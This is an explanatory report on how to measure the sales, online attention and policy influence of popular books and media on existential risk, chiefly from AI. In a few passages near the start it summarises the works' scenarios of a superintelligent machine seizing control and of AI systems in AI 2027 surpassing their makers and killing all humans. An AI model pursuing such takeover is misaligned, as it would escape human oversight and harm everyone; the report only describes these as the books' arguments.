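# Measuring the Reach and Policy Uptake of Popular Books and Media on Existential Risk

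## What reach and policy uptake mean, and which books and media are at issue

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse from which humanity could never recover its potential. Since 2014, a handful of books, videos and web essays have aimed to alert general readers and governments to such risks, mainly those from artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered diseases. Over the same years, the United Nations and several governments began to discuss the subject. It is hard to establish how far these works caused that discussion, and any attempt starts by measuring reach and policy uptake separately.

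Reach is the number of people who bought, read, watched or heard of a work, each counted separately. Policy uptake is the appearance of a work or its ideas in official texts, speeches or decisions. It ranges from a mention in a speech to an adopted measure, such as a law or a new public body. A work can rank high on one measure and low on the other. For example, a documentary could draw ten million viewers and leave no trace in any official document, while a technical report with three hundred readers could have its proposals adopted as a regulation.

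### Existential risk and longtermism

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk". *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. Existential risks affect everyone and allow no recovery; they would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A conventional world war does not qualify, because the survivors could rebuild, and neither does a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan. The philosopher Toby Ord noted in *The Precipice Revisited*, a talk from February 2024, that Covid did not qualify either.

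Besides extinction, the definition includes a world tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, even with billions of people alive under it. Ord's wording, which Convergence Analysis quotes in *Are existential risks just about humanity*, covers both cases with the phrase "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential".

Searching documents for the term "existential risk" is an unreliable way to find the idea. The Future of Humanity Institute (2015), Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, called the term "a piece of jargon" and observed that everyone understands "extinction risk". A search can miss a minister who adopts the whole idea without using the phrase, and searching for "existential" alone can return irrelevant results, such as a minister talking about a steelworks.

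Longtermism is the view that positively influencing the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. Its best-known advocate, the philosopher William MacAskill, reasons that if where people live doesn't affect their moral worth, neither does when they live. Longtermists usually care a great deal about existential risk, since extinction would leave humanity with no future, but people can care about existential risk without being longtermists. According to the entry *The Precipice* on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Ord thinks the harm to people alive now is already a strong enough reason to act. An official who worries about engineered pandemics has taken up existential risk but may have no interest in longtermism, so the two need to be counted separately.

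### The works

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that a machine far more capable than people in nearly every field could gain control of the future, and that its makers would find it very hard to give it goals compatible with human survival. Bostrom had given an early version of this argument in the 2002 paper, imagining a machine that is told to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device to do so, and kills the person who asked.

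Ord's *The Precipice* followed on 5 March 2020. Ord argued that reducing existential risk is the fundamental challenge of our time, and that humanity entered a period of heightened danger with the first atomic test in 1945. The book estimated the risks over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 for pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change.

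*What We Owe the Future* (August 2022) is MacAskill's case for longtermism. Extinction is one of its several subjects. MacAskill also worried that AI could lock humanity into a permanent dystopia, and devoted chapters to the collapse of civilisation and to technological stagnation.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the bluntest of the books, appeared on 16 September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) claimed that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques, every person on Earth will die. They want governments to prevent its creation. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and they were open about wanting to win over both people in power and ordinary readers.

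The fifth work, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), is a free website posted on 3 April 2025. It tells the story of a fictional company whose AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass their makers. It has two endings, and in the darker one the machines kill all humans by mid-2030, as the Irish Examiner recounted in *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. The authors later delayed their predicted dates, then moved them earlier again. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in November 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

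*AI 2027* makes a prediction and expressly declines to recommend anything, which limits what uptake could mean for it. The scenario could alarm a government, but it contains no policy to enact. Its sequel, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), sets out a plan under which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040, and a later researcher could check official decisions against that plan.

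### From a copy to a decision

Six links lie between a copy of one of these works and a government decision. Each needs its own instrument.

| Link | How to observe it | Why the next link may fail |
|---|---|---|
| Copy obtained | Retail sales data, bestseller lists; page views for a website | Many owners never open the book |
| Work read | Viewing time for video; readers' own reports | Readers forget or misunderstand |
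| Idea remembered | Surveys that ask people to explain the idea | Knowing an idea is different from accepting it |
| Opinion changed | Experiments that assign people at random to read or watch | Most people who change their minds never write an official text |
| Work cited | Searches of official documents, hand coding of speeches | A citation can decorate a decision that officials had already made |
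| Measure adopted | Laws, budgets and new bodies, with process tracing to find their causes | |

Process tracing, in the last row, means testing a causal claim about one case by asking which documents, dates and testimony each rival explanation predicts.

Even the first link must be measured carefully. On the day Yudkowsky and Soares's book came out, MIRI, in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025), offered support to reading groups, potentially including copies of the book. A reader who gets a copy that way has not chosen to pay for it. The same is true of copies from a bulk purchase, an order of many copies by one buyer, often an organisation that gives them away. *AI 2027* has no copies to count, since anyone can read, hear or watch it for free.

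A large number at one link implies little about the next, mostly because the audience shrinks along the way. The social psychologist William McGuire split persuasion into twelve steps, which run from exposure through attention, comprehension and a change of attitude to behaviour. *Information-Processing Paradigm*, from The Communication Initiative, explains that nobody reaches a step without passing all the earlier ones. *The VERB™ Campaign Logic Model*, an account of how one health campaign planned its evaluation, concludes that because a campaign loses part of its audience at every stage, it needs very high exposure to produce any effect that a researcher could detect.

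*Good Arts, Good Mental Health®*, an evaluation of an Australian campaign that promoted the arts as good for mental wellbeing, gives an idea of the losses. Of 661 people in Western Australia, 24 percent were aware of the message. Of those, 49 percent understood it. Of the people who understood, 97 percent agreed, and of the people who agreed, 72 percent intended to act. Multiplying the four figures gives

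0.24 × 0.49 × 0.97 × 0.72 ≈ 0.08,

or about 54 people out of 661, who still had to do the thing they intended. Almost all of the loss came from people who had never noticed the message or had not understood it.

In the evaluation, 89 percent of the whole sample agreed with the campaign's message, but only 24 percent were aware of the campaign, so most of the people who agreed must have got their opinion somewhere else. Similarly, a poll that found wide agreement with Bostrom or Ord would not by itself show that people got their views from either author.

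For the links nearer to government, the closest model comes from research on how practitioners use scholarship. Landry, Amara and Lamari (2001), in *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization*, asked 1,229 Canadian social scientists in 1998 what had become of their work over the previous five years. The number who could report success fell at each rung:

- 868 had passed results on to practitioners
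- 800 believed that practitioners had read and understood them
- 630 had seen their work cited
- 534 reported efforts to adopt their results
- 460 reported influence on decisions
- 412 reported that practitioners had applied the results

The finding that a third of scholars reached the top rung is probably too high, because the scholars rated themselves and an answer of "sometimes" was enough to count. Where scholars dropped off is more useful to know than how many reached the top. The largest loss was at the bottom, among the 361 who rarely or never passed anything on, and the next largest was between being read and being cited.

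Kite, Gale and colleagues (2018), in *From awareness to behaviour*, remarked that campaign planners commonly use step models like these but rarely test them. The models also tend to describe one person going through every step, but *Using Theory to Design Evaluations of Communication Campaigns* notes that effects can also travel through social and institutional paths. In policy, these indirect paths are probably the usual ones. For example, a student buys the book, a think-tank researcher reads it, a speechwriter cites it, and a minister who has never opened it signs the measure. The percentages for each step then cannot be multiplied together, because they are percentages of different groups of people.

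### The public, elites and insider networks

It therefore matters whose reading and opinions a number describes. An ordinary opinion poll samples the general public. Elites are the much smaller group of legislators, officials, advisers and journalists who write policy or shape what policymakers hear. Britain has 650 members of Parliament among roughly 55 million adults, so only about one in forty polls of 2,000 adults would include one. A book unknown to 99 percent of the public could be familiar to half the officials who work on its subject, and no public survey would show it.

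An insider network consists of the researchers, advisers, funders and campaigners who have direct access to officials, regardless of what the public has read. A legislator with no ties to these people is part of the elite but not of the network.

The main difficulty in separating a book's influence from that of personal networks is that authors can be insiders too. Fitch, who interviewed Ord about *The Precipice* for the Los Angeles Review of Books, introduced Ord as someone who had advised the UK Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. According to its *About Us* page, the AI Futures Project put *AI 2027* on the open web and also ran more than thirty rounds of a four-hour simulation exercise, whose players have included congressional staffers and journalists. If a staffer later talks about a race to superintelligence, the idea could equally well have come from the website or the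 exercise.

### Two accounts of how the subject reached governments

One account credits the books with getting officials to take existential risk seriously. An official who brought up human extinction in a meeting in 2013 risked sounding like a crank. A serious book by an Oxford philosopher made the subject respectable and gave officials a vocabulary, along with figures like Ord's 1 in 10 to use in briefings. This account allows that insiders also mattered. Some of them may have entered the field because they had read Bostrom or Ord, in which case the network of insiders is partly a product of the books.

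On the other account, people with access to policymakers brought the ideas into government and used the books as introductions. An adviser whom a minister already trusts does not need a bestseller, though one can help. Bostrom had also published the definition of existential risk, and a sketch of the danger from superintelligence, twelve years before the book. Someone who favors the first account could reply that the journal article failed to influence governments in those twelve years and a readable book then succeeded. But the Future of Humanity Institute and Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk were also founded in that period, in 2005 and 2012, so the dates fit either account.

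Landry and colleagues' findings partly support both accounts. Personal contacts, committee seats and similar ties between scholars and practitioners made it more likely that research got passed on. They may also have made practitioners more likely to read it, though that result is weak (a p-value of 0.13). The ties made no detectable difference at later stages. Practitioners' receptiveness, as judged by the scholars, was associated with success at every stage up to influence. Access may therefore help a book reach officials but do little afterwards. The two accounts disagree about whether popular books help make officials receptive, and a survey of Canadian social scientists cannot settle that.

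Events complicate both accounts. Ord described how AI risk went from an academic worry to a topic in global governance in about sixteen months, starting in October 2022. His chronology includes US export controls on chips, the release of ChatGPT, public warnings from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and statements by scientists and former world leaders. It includes no books, although Ord elsewhere counts a British prime minister's quotation from *The Precipice* as a sign of progress.

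Choosing between the accounts requires asking what would have happened if the book or film had not appeared. Researchers who study the use of knowledge have long built this counterfactual into their definitions. Landry and colleagues define use as instrumental when a study leads to a decision that "would not have been made otherwise", and as symbolic when decision-makers use the study to legitimate a view they already hold.

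Suppose an adviser gives a minister *The Precipice*, and a month later the minister quotes it in a speech about pandemics. The transcript alone doesn't show whether the book affected policy. Without the book, the adviser might have handed over a ten-page briefing with the same argument, and the minister might have given the same speech with a different quotation. In that case, the book had almost no effect on policy. But if the adviser only cared about pandemics because of the book, the speech might otherwise have been about another subject. Only earlier drafts, dates and the memories of the people involved could show which happened.

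## Counting copies sold and reading bestseller lists

Shops scan a barcode whenever they sell a book, so sales should be the easiest of the six links to count. But the firms that collect the scans charge for the data, and publishers rarely volunteer their own totals. No reliable lifetime figure is public for any of the four books, so anyone who wants one has to estimate it from weekly charts, passing remarks and guesses.

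### Sales trackers

BookScan is the most reliable source. The research firm Circana runs it in the United States, and Nielsen runs a service of the same name in Britain. Both collect data on printed book sales from shop tills and online retailers. Publishers Weekly (2025), a trade magazine that bases its charts on the American data, lists the sources as independent and chain bookstores, wholesalers and independent distributors. People in the trade usually estimate that BookScan covers about 85 percent of American print sales.

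BookScan leaves out e-books, audiobooks, copies that authors sell after talks, and most copies that libraries buy. Each sales-tracking service covers one country, so calculating a translated book's worldwide sales requires adding up figures from each country. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has an audiobook and many translations, according to Wikipedia, and no single tracker covers them all.

BookScan counts some free copies as sales but misses others. If a charity orders a thousand copies from an online shop and posts them to students, BookScan counts them all as sales, but it counts none if the charity orders them from the publisher's warehouse. *The Precipice* is the book most exposed to this problem. 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice, offers a free copy to anyone who joins its newsletter, and a partner called Impact Books posts it. University groups could also order books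 on effective altruism through a scheme called EA Books Direct, as MacAskill noted in *Announcing What We Owe The Future* (2022).

Even accurate counts mislead people who don't ask which books and which period they cover. Willison's *No, Most Books Don't Sell Only a Dozen Copies* corrects a popular claim that half of all books sell fewer than twelve copies. The claim came from a misreading of numbers released in an antitrust case involving the publisher Penguin. A similar statistic, that most books sell only 99 copies, covered a single year's sales of every title in BookScan's system, most of which presumably had their best years long ago.

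A full BookScan record requires a subscription, but Publishers Weekly prints some unit counts, and they are enough to put limits on the first week of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Bestsellers* (2025) ranks it 13th in nonfiction for the week that ended on 20 September 2025, without giving a count. The following week's chart, Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), gives each book's sales for the week and for the year so far. David McCullough's *History Matters* had come out that month and had ranked ninth in its first week. By the end of its second week it had sold 15,205 copies, 5,988 of them in that second week. In its first week it therefore sold at most

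15,205 − 5,988 = 9,217 copies.

Yudkowsky and Soares's book, four places lower, cannot have sold more than that.

The lower limit has to be estimated. *Don't Believe Everything You Think*, a self-help book, ranked 15th in both weeks. It sold 6,006 copies in the later week and had averaged about 6,700 a week over the year, so it probably sold around 6,000 in the earlier one. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* outsold it that week, so it sold between about 6,000 and 9,200 American hardcovers in its first week. In its second week it was not in the top 25, and the 25th-ranked book sold 3,694 copies, so it sold fewer than 13,000 over the two weeks.

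These figures exclude e-books, audiobooks and sales in Britain. Audio sales could be substantial, since MIRI (2025) reported that the book had made Audible's best-of-the-year list.

### Publishers' statements and outside estimates

Publishers know how many copies they have sold in every format, and authors get royalty statements. But both choose when to disclose these figures, and a publisher usually doesn't publicize disappointing sales. A claim of "copies sold" may also mean copies shipped to shops, which can return the ones they don't sell.

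Announced print runs are even weaker evidence of sales. Publishers Weekly reported an announced print run of 350,000 copies for *Billion-Dollar Ransom*, a James Patterson thriller published in September 2025. This is how many copies the publisher planned to print, and publishers have an incentive to sound confident.

When MIRI described the book's success to donors in late 2025, it gave a rank but no unit count. It also disclosed that producing and promoting the book had cost far more than any income from it. This loss is weak evidence about sales, because MIRI ran the book as a campaign to raise an alarm and did not expect to profit.

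Outsiders with little sales data often estimate a book's sales from its online reviews. Manifold's *How many copies of Yudkowsky and Soares' book will be sold* was a play-money prediction market on the book's worldwide sales in its first year. One trader started from *Replacing Guilt*, which Soares had self-published and which had 253 reader ratings on Goodreads. Common rules of thumb assume ten or twenty copies sold per rating, so the trader multiplied by twenty and got about 5,000 copies. The trader suspected this was too high, because people in Soares's circle are much more likely than most readers to leave a review.

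Someone else replied that Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* had 17,937 ratings. Multiplying by twenty would imply sales of nearly 360,000, but Yudkowsky gave the story away online. Ratings count only the readers who rate a book, and the number of buyers per rating depends on the book's audience, price and age. The method can do little more than distinguish a book that sold a few thousand copies from one that sold a million.

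Manifold's forecast also needs careful reading. In early 2026 its traders put a 78 percent chance on sales of 20,000 to 99,999 copies, yet the site displayed an "expected" figure of 201,991, about twice the top of that range. That figure is an average over all possible outcomes. Traders had left a combined 2 percent on sales of a million or more, because betting against such unlikely outcomes ties up money for a tiny return. If each range is represented by its midpoint, that 2 percent accounts for more than a third of the average.

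### The 2015 forecast

The gap between an average and a likely outcome also appears in the most detailed public attempt to forecast sales of books from this movement. In 2015, Effective Altruism Outreach, a team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, was helping to promote books by Peter Singer and MacAskill. It wanted to know how many copies would sell and whether its marketing would make any difference.

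The team had no access to publishers' sales forecasts, so it tried to reconstruct them from advances, which publishers pay authors before publication and base on the sales they expect. The team did not disclose the rule of thumb it used. For example, if a publisher pays an advance of $150,000 and the author earns $2.50 a copy, the book would have to sell 60,000 copies before the author's royalties covered the advance.

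The results were mean lifetime sales of about:

- 10,000 for Nick Cooney's *How To Be Great At Doing Good*
- 20,000 for Singer's *The Most Good You Can Do*
- 60,000 for MacAskill's *Doing Good Better*
- 300,000 for Larissa MacFarquhar's *Strangers Drowning*

Most of the inputs were uncertain. The team knew the exact advance only for MacAskill and estimated the others from media reports and conversations. Several publishers had bid for MacAskill's book, and the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder with the most optimistic forecast, so working backwards from the winning bid gives an estimate that most of the publishers would have thought too high. There are no public sales totals for the four books, so outsiders cannot check how accurate the forecasts were.

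The team warned that readers should expect all four books to do significantly worse than these means in the median case, because book sales seem to follow a power law. Under a power law, the share of books that sell more than x copies is proportional to x^(−a) for some positive number a. Each doubling of x cuts that share by the same fraction, and a few enormous sellers pull the mean far above the median. The team thought that the median professionally published book probably sold fewer than 1,000 copies, and that the biggest sellers sold thousands of times as many.

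If a is 1.2, mean sales are six times the minimum, while median sales are only about 1.8 times the minimum. If the distribution of possible sales for a single book had the same shape, a mean forecast of 60,000 copies for *Doing Good Better* would imply an even chance of selling fewer than about 18,000.

The evidence that sales follow an exact power law is weaker than the evidence that they are very unequal. For the power law, the team cited a 2007 paper, evidently *Power-law distributions in empirical data* by Aaron Clauset and colleagues. Its book data cover 633 American titles that had each sold at least two million copies. Hardly any philosophy book sells close to that many. The inequality, however, is visible in any week's chart. In the week ending 27 September 2025, Kamala Harris's memoir sold 170,124 hardcover copies, 46 times as many as the book in 25th place.

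### Marketing, quality and luck

The team used a toy model of word of mouth to explain how sales become so unequal. The model starts with five new books, each with one buyer. Each later customer picks a past purchase at random and buys the same book, so a book that gets an early sale becomes more likely to get the next one.

In this model, luck alone can produce very different sales for five books that are equally good and have the same launch. The chance that a given book misses the first new sale is 4/5. If it misses, its chance of missing the next is 5/6, then 6/7, and so on, so its chance of missing all of the first t new sales is 4/(4 + t). After fifteen new sales, the book still has a 21 percent chance of having sold only its first copy.

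The model shows how equal books can end up with very unequal sales. It doesn't generate a true power law, even with many more books, because that requires new titles to keep arriving while the old ones sell.

The team then let marketing determine the number of initial buyers, n, and let quality determine j, the likelihood that people recommend the book. If word of mouth runs freely for a time t, sales grow roughly as

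n × e^(jt).

Doubling n doubles sales, but doubling j increases them far more. If jt rises from 2 to 4, sales rise from about 7 times the initial number of buyers to about 55 times. The team concluded that quality probably matters more than marketing. That conclusion depends on treating the two as separate, but a campaign that gets podcasters and student groups to recommend a book also raises j without improving the book.

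The team answered "not very" when asked how confident it could be afterwards that its efforts had made a difference. If a book sold extremely poorly, though, the team said its promoters could be fairly sure they had achieved very little. A success could come from marketing, quality or luck, and the sales figures would look the same in each case.

A publisher can launch a book only once, but researchers have separated quality from luck by launching other products several times. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts reported an experiment in which more than 14,000 people chose among 48 unknown songs on a website. Some saw no download counts, and the rest were divided among eight copies of the site, each showing its own counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for most songs almost any result was possible, from a hit on one copy of the site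 to a flop on another.

The effect of a single outside influence, such as a celebrity endorsement, is easier to isolate. In a 2014 study of Oprah Winfrey's book club, the economist Craig Garthwaite found that her endorsements raised sales of the chosen titles and of other books by the same authors. But they did not enlarge the market, and total sales of adult fiction fell, probably because the chosen books were more difficult than what people would otherwise have bought. Similarly, a celebrity's praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's book might attract buyers who would otherwise have bought another book about the dangers of AI. Sales of the endorsed book would then rise, while the number of people who had read anything on the subject stayed the same.

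### The best figures for the four books

The figure in circulation for *What We Owe the Future* is 100,000 copies. It goes back to *Contra Stone On EA*, a post by Scott Alexander, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. Scene Wiki, an automated index of the blog, dates the passage to 30 May 2024.

Alexander mentioned book sales only as a comparison in an argument about charity. The writer Lyman Stone had argued that effective altruism had little effect on charity, since giving in the San Francisco Bay Area was only slightly above average. Alexander replied that the area would need about 500,000 effective altruists before Stone's method could detect them, and that MacAskill's book had sold "only 100,000 copies in the whole world". His point would have been almost as strong if the book had sold half or twice as many.

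The post gives no source. Scene Wiki's *What We Owe The Future* page reproduces the links its archive has kept from Alexander's posts, and it has none for this sentence, though it has several for other passages about the book. Alexander may have heard the number from someone who knew, and it isn't implausible. But it's unclear from the post whether the number includes e-books, audio, translations or copies that groups bought to give away. In *Copies sold of What We Owe the Future*, someone asked other effective altruists for the total or a way to estimate it, and no answer appears.

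The sales figure for Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is even less well supported. A trader on Manifold, looking for comparisons, wrote that it and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* had each sold 50,000 to 100,000 copies in their first year, but also gave no source.

| Book | Best available figure | Source and date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Superintelligence* (2014) | 50,000 to 100,000 in the first year | Trader on Manifold, 2025, unsourced | Not stated |
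| *The Precipice* (2020) | No public figure | None | None |
| *What We Owe the Future* (2022) | 100,000 | Astral Codex Ten, May 2024, unsourced | Worldwide, formats not stated |
| *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) | About 6,000 to 9,200 in the first week | Worked out from Publishers Weekly, September 2025 | US hardcovers, including pre-orders |

The figures in this table aren't comparable enough to rank the books. The only one based on scanned sales covers a single week in one country, while another is a rumoured worldwide total for almost two years. It would be fairer to compare the *Superintelligence* figure with the range Manifold traders favoured for first-year sales of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, 20,000 to 99,999 copies, but both are guesses.

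### How the New York Times compiles its list

Since unit counts are scarce, authors and campaigners usually quote a rank on the New York Times bestseller list. Shops and online sellers across the United States report their weekly sales to the newspaper in confidence. Its staff use the reports to rank the titles but publish neither the number of copies nor the names of the shops. The novelist William Peter Blatty sued the newspaper unsuccessfully in 1983 because the list had left out *Legion*. The newspaper argued that the list was editorial content and not an objective tally.

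The New York Times publishes several bestseller lists, and a book's rank can differ between them. One covers hardcover nonfiction. Another combines print and e-books, so a new hardcover competes with more titles there. A separate list covers advice, how-to and miscellaneous books. All of them count only sales in the United States.

The date on a list is also about two weeks later than the sales behind it. The New York Times' *Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025), dated 21 September, ranks books by their sales in the week that ended on 6 September. A researcher comparing a rank with search interest or press coverage should use the sales week.

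The editors decide whether to include bulk purchases, using criteria they don't disclose. If some shops reported bulk orders for a ranked book, the editors print a dagger (†) beside its title. Readers can't tell from the dagger how many copies were ordered in bulk, who bought them or how many the editors had already excluded.

Authors adapt to these rules. Before the release of *What We Owe the Future*, its campaign told supporters that "organic" sales were critical, meaning orders of 20 or fewer copies from individual accounts, with no giveaway or reimbursement involved. This was the campaign's working definition, and the Times has never published a threshold. MacAskill also gave out links to different shops in different places, because sales spread across many sellers help a book get onto the lists.

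Pre-orders matter most. A shop that takes an order in March for a book due in August records the sale when it ships the copy, so months of orders are counted in one week. Suppose 300 people a week pre-order a book for 24 weeks. Those 7,200 sales would not put the book on any chart if they were counted as they came in, but counted in a single week they would have ranked it 14th on the Publishers Weekly list for late September 2025.

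Early orders are also meant to persuade shops to stock the book. MacAskill worried that booksellers would take *What We Owe the Future* for "just another philosophy book" and order few copies. He pointed out that they had run out of *Superintelligence* after a tweet by Elon Musk. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares likewise asked for pre-orders to raise both the first-week rank and the size of the print run.

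Many books sell far more in their first week than in their second. *The Biblio Diet*, a religious health book that came out in the same month as Yudkowsky and Soares's book, fell from about 22,200 copies to 4,332.

### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

The book went on sale on Tuesday 16 September 2025. The sales week ended on Saturday, so the book's first rank reflects five days in the shops plus all the pre-orders. On the Times lists for that week, dated 5 October, it came seventh in combined print and e-book nonfiction and eighth in hardcover nonfiction. Publishers Weekly ranked it 13th for the same sales week.

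The gap between eighth and 13th arises because Publishers Weekly ranks cookbooks and self-help alongside other nonfiction, not because the two publications estimated the book's sales differently. Five of the twelve books above Yudkowsky and Soares's were in those categories: Mel Robbins's *The Let Them Theory*, *The Biblio Diet* and three cookbooks. Without them the book comes eighth. Removing the same five moves Jill Lepore's *We the People* from 11th to sixth, which is its place in The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025), an archive copy of the Times list.

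Pre-orders probably made up most of the first week's sales. *What are we doing about the MIRI book inbound?*, a discussion from before the launch, repeated a figure of about 5,000 pre-orders from a question-and-answer session. If those were all American hardcovers, they were between half and five-sixths of the week's estimated sales. That share is rough, because some may have been e-books or foreign orders, and more pre-orders presumably came in afterwards.

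Participants in the discussion also repeated a claim that another 20,000 pre-orders would make the book number one. Those orders would probably not have been enough, because Matthew McConaughey's *Poems & Prayers* topped the Times list that week with about 37,000 hardcovers sold, by BookScan's count.

Some pre-orders came from groups. One participant mentioned ordering 50 copies for Mox, which was planning a signing with Soares, and encouraged other organisations to hold similar events. Fifty copies is less than 1 percent of the week's sales. On release day, MIRI told supporters that the first week mattered a lot for the bestseller lists and suggested buying a few extra copies as Christmas presents. A few copies per person would look like ordinary demand to any retailer.

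It is less clear how long the book stayed on the Times list. It had dropped out of the Publishers Weekly top 25 by its second week, when Harris's memoir and several other new titles arrived. But roughly half of those 25 were cookbooks, self-help and similar books that the Times ranks on other lists, so the book could still have held one of the lowest of the fifteen places in hardcover nonfiction.

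### The dispute over What We Owe the Future

MacAskill's book reached seventh place on the hardcover nonfiction list in August 2022, with a dagger. Some effective altruists who congratulated him online asked how much of the result came from organisations ordering copies in bulk to give away. One asked specifically about organisations MacAskill was affiliated with and the student groups they funded. The question was reasonable, because MacAskill's announcement had invited anyone who wanted 20 or more copies for the autumn term to get in touch about a central order, and had said that local groups could use funding to buy copies for their members.

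A member of the launch team replied that MacAskill was speaking at a couple of events whose organisers had bought many copies for attendees. Several university groups had also placed large orders early in the summer for their autumn reading groups. The team had encouraged early orders because the publisher planned to print only as many copies as for a typical philosophy book, and a reprint could take more than a month. The team member said these purchases "constituted a minority of sales".

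Another participant then asked whether "a minority" meant just under half, or something like 10 percent or 1 percent, but the thread doesn't contain a percentage. The participant also doubted that orders from affiliated organisations were the only or best way to avoid running out of stock.

A later chart shows how much the answer matters. In the week that ended on 27 September 2025, the 13th-placed hardcover at Publishers Weekly sold 7,562 copies. If the compilers had removed 10 percent of those as bulk purchases, the book would have kept its place, but removing 49 percent, still a minority, would have dropped it to 23rd. Even an exact percentage would not reveal what rank MacAskill's book would have had without its bulk orders, because nobody outside the newspaper knows how many of them the editors had counted.

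The reply gave a plausible, innocent reason for the orders, and nothing suggests that the campaign tried to deceive the Times. Reading groups are also a good way to get a book read. But these orders don't measure demand from the general public, which is what people usually take a bestseller rank to show.

Sales figures that exclude bulk orders can still include coordinated buying. In a 2022 review, Alexander recalled being puzzled when a copy of *What We Owe the Future* arrived, before remembering that leading effective altruists had asked everyone to pre-order it in March. A filter for bulk purchases would not catch this single copy, which Alexander paid for and later read. A movement with several thousand committed members could supply a good part of a first week's sales in this way.

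### Reading a rank

The number of copies a book must sell to reach a given rank changes from week to week. The 13th-ranked book sold 7,562 copies in the chart for late September 2025, and the book in that position two weeks later sold 10,251 (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The book in 25th place, the last on the chart, sold 2,530 copies in the first week of September and 3,694 three weeks later (Publishers Weekly, 2025). Publishers bring out many of their biggest titles in autumn, so a book that ranks eighth in October may have outsold one that ranked fifth in a quiet month. *What We Owe the Future* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* reached seventh and eighth place in hardcover nonfiction three years apart, and we can't tell from those ranks which had the bigger launch.

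A high rank shows that a book sold several thousand copies in a week through American shops, which very few books on philosophy or AI ever do, but it is poor evidence of total sales. At 500 copies a week, a book sells over 100,000 in four years without coming close to a bestseller list, and student reading lists and free-copy schemes produce this kind of slow sale. *The Precipice* may well have found its readers this way, though no public count exists to confirm it.

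Appearing on the list also increases a book's sales. MacAskill's announcement cited a 2004 study of hardcover novels by the economist Alan Sorensen, which found that an appearance raised first-year sales by 13 or 14 percent on average, and by 57 percent for first-time authors. To separate the effect of the listing from the popularity that earned it, Sorensen used delays in the list and books that had sold enough to qualify but that the newspaper had accidentally left out. If the average effect held for nonfiction, a listed book that sold 50,000 copies in its first year would have sold about 6,000 fewer without the listing. Yudkowsky and Soares sold roughly that many American hardcovers in their first week.

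## Measuring attention online: searches, page views and viewing time

Sales figures miss people who heard about a book on a podcast, looked it up and never bought it. Many of these people leave traces online, as searches, page views or minutes of video watched. For *AI 2027*, which is free, these traces are the main evidence of reach. They cost little to collect, but they are easy to misread because each company that publishes them scales the numbers or defines a view in its own way.

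### The Google Trends index

Google Trends is a free tool that graphs the popularity of searches from 2004 onwards. It doesn't show how many people searched. Google draws a sample of searches, works out what share of them were for the chosen term in each period, and rescales the shares so that the highest is 100:

index = 100 × (share in this period) ÷ (highest share in the window).

Suppose a book's title makes up 20 of every million searches in the week it comes out and 5 of every million in a week the following spring. The launch week scores 100 and the spring week scores 25. All the terms on a graph share one scale, so adding a rival term that peaks at 2,000 searches per million sets the rival's peak at 100. The book's launch week then falls to 1 and its spring week to 0.25, which is too small to see, even though interest in the book hasn't changed.

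Lengthening the window can have the same effect. If the title reaches 80 searches per million two years later, the launch week's score drops from 100 to 25. Anyone who quotes a reading should therefore give the window, the country and the other terms on the graph.

Because the index measures a share of all searches, it can fall while searches for a title rise. Suppose people make a billion searches one week and two billion in a later one, and the title's share slips from 20 per million to 15. The number of searches for it rises from 20,000 to 30,000, but the index falls from 100 to 75. Google News Initiative's *Google Trends understanding the data* warns that a falling line means a shrinking share, not necessarily fewer searches.

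Researchers can compare search terms of very different popularity by using a third term in between. If a book peaks at a tenth of the middle term's level, and the middle term peaks at a tenth of the rival's, then the rival's peak is a hundred times the book's. Each term then has a peak reading of at least 10 on each graph, so rounding to whole numbers distorts the comparison less.

### Noise, zeros and ambiguous words

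Few people search for existential risk, and the index is least reliable for rare searches because chance affects how many of them land in Google's sample. In a random sample, the typical error in a count of n is about √n. The error is therefore about 20, or 5 percent, for a title with 400 searches in a week's sample, and about 3, or 33 percent, for a title with 9. A researcher can download the same series on several days to see how much the values vary.

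Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect people's privacy, and warns that a one-off spike for an obscure term may be just this noise. Terms with too few searches appear as 0. If the graph for a philosophy book shows zeros with one spike, the spike could be a burst of real interest, steady low interest that crossed the threshold once, or noise.

The books' titles are also ambiguous search terms. "Precipice" is an ordinary English word and the title of a 2024 novel by Robert Harris. *Superintelligence* is also a comedy film released in November 2020, so a jump in searches for the word that month would probably have nothing to do with Bostrom's book. In 2025, Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs.

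Google Trends lets users choose between a search term, which matches the words people typed, and a topic, which is Google's own grouping of searches about the same thing. Google recommends topics where possible because they cover every language, misspellings and alternative names, which is useful for a book with many translations. But users have to trust Google's grouping, and a topic for superintelligence would mix Bostrom's readers with people curious about Meta. A search term such as "what we owe the future" almost certainly refers to the book, but it misses people who type "macaskill book". It is safest to run both and investigate if the results differ.

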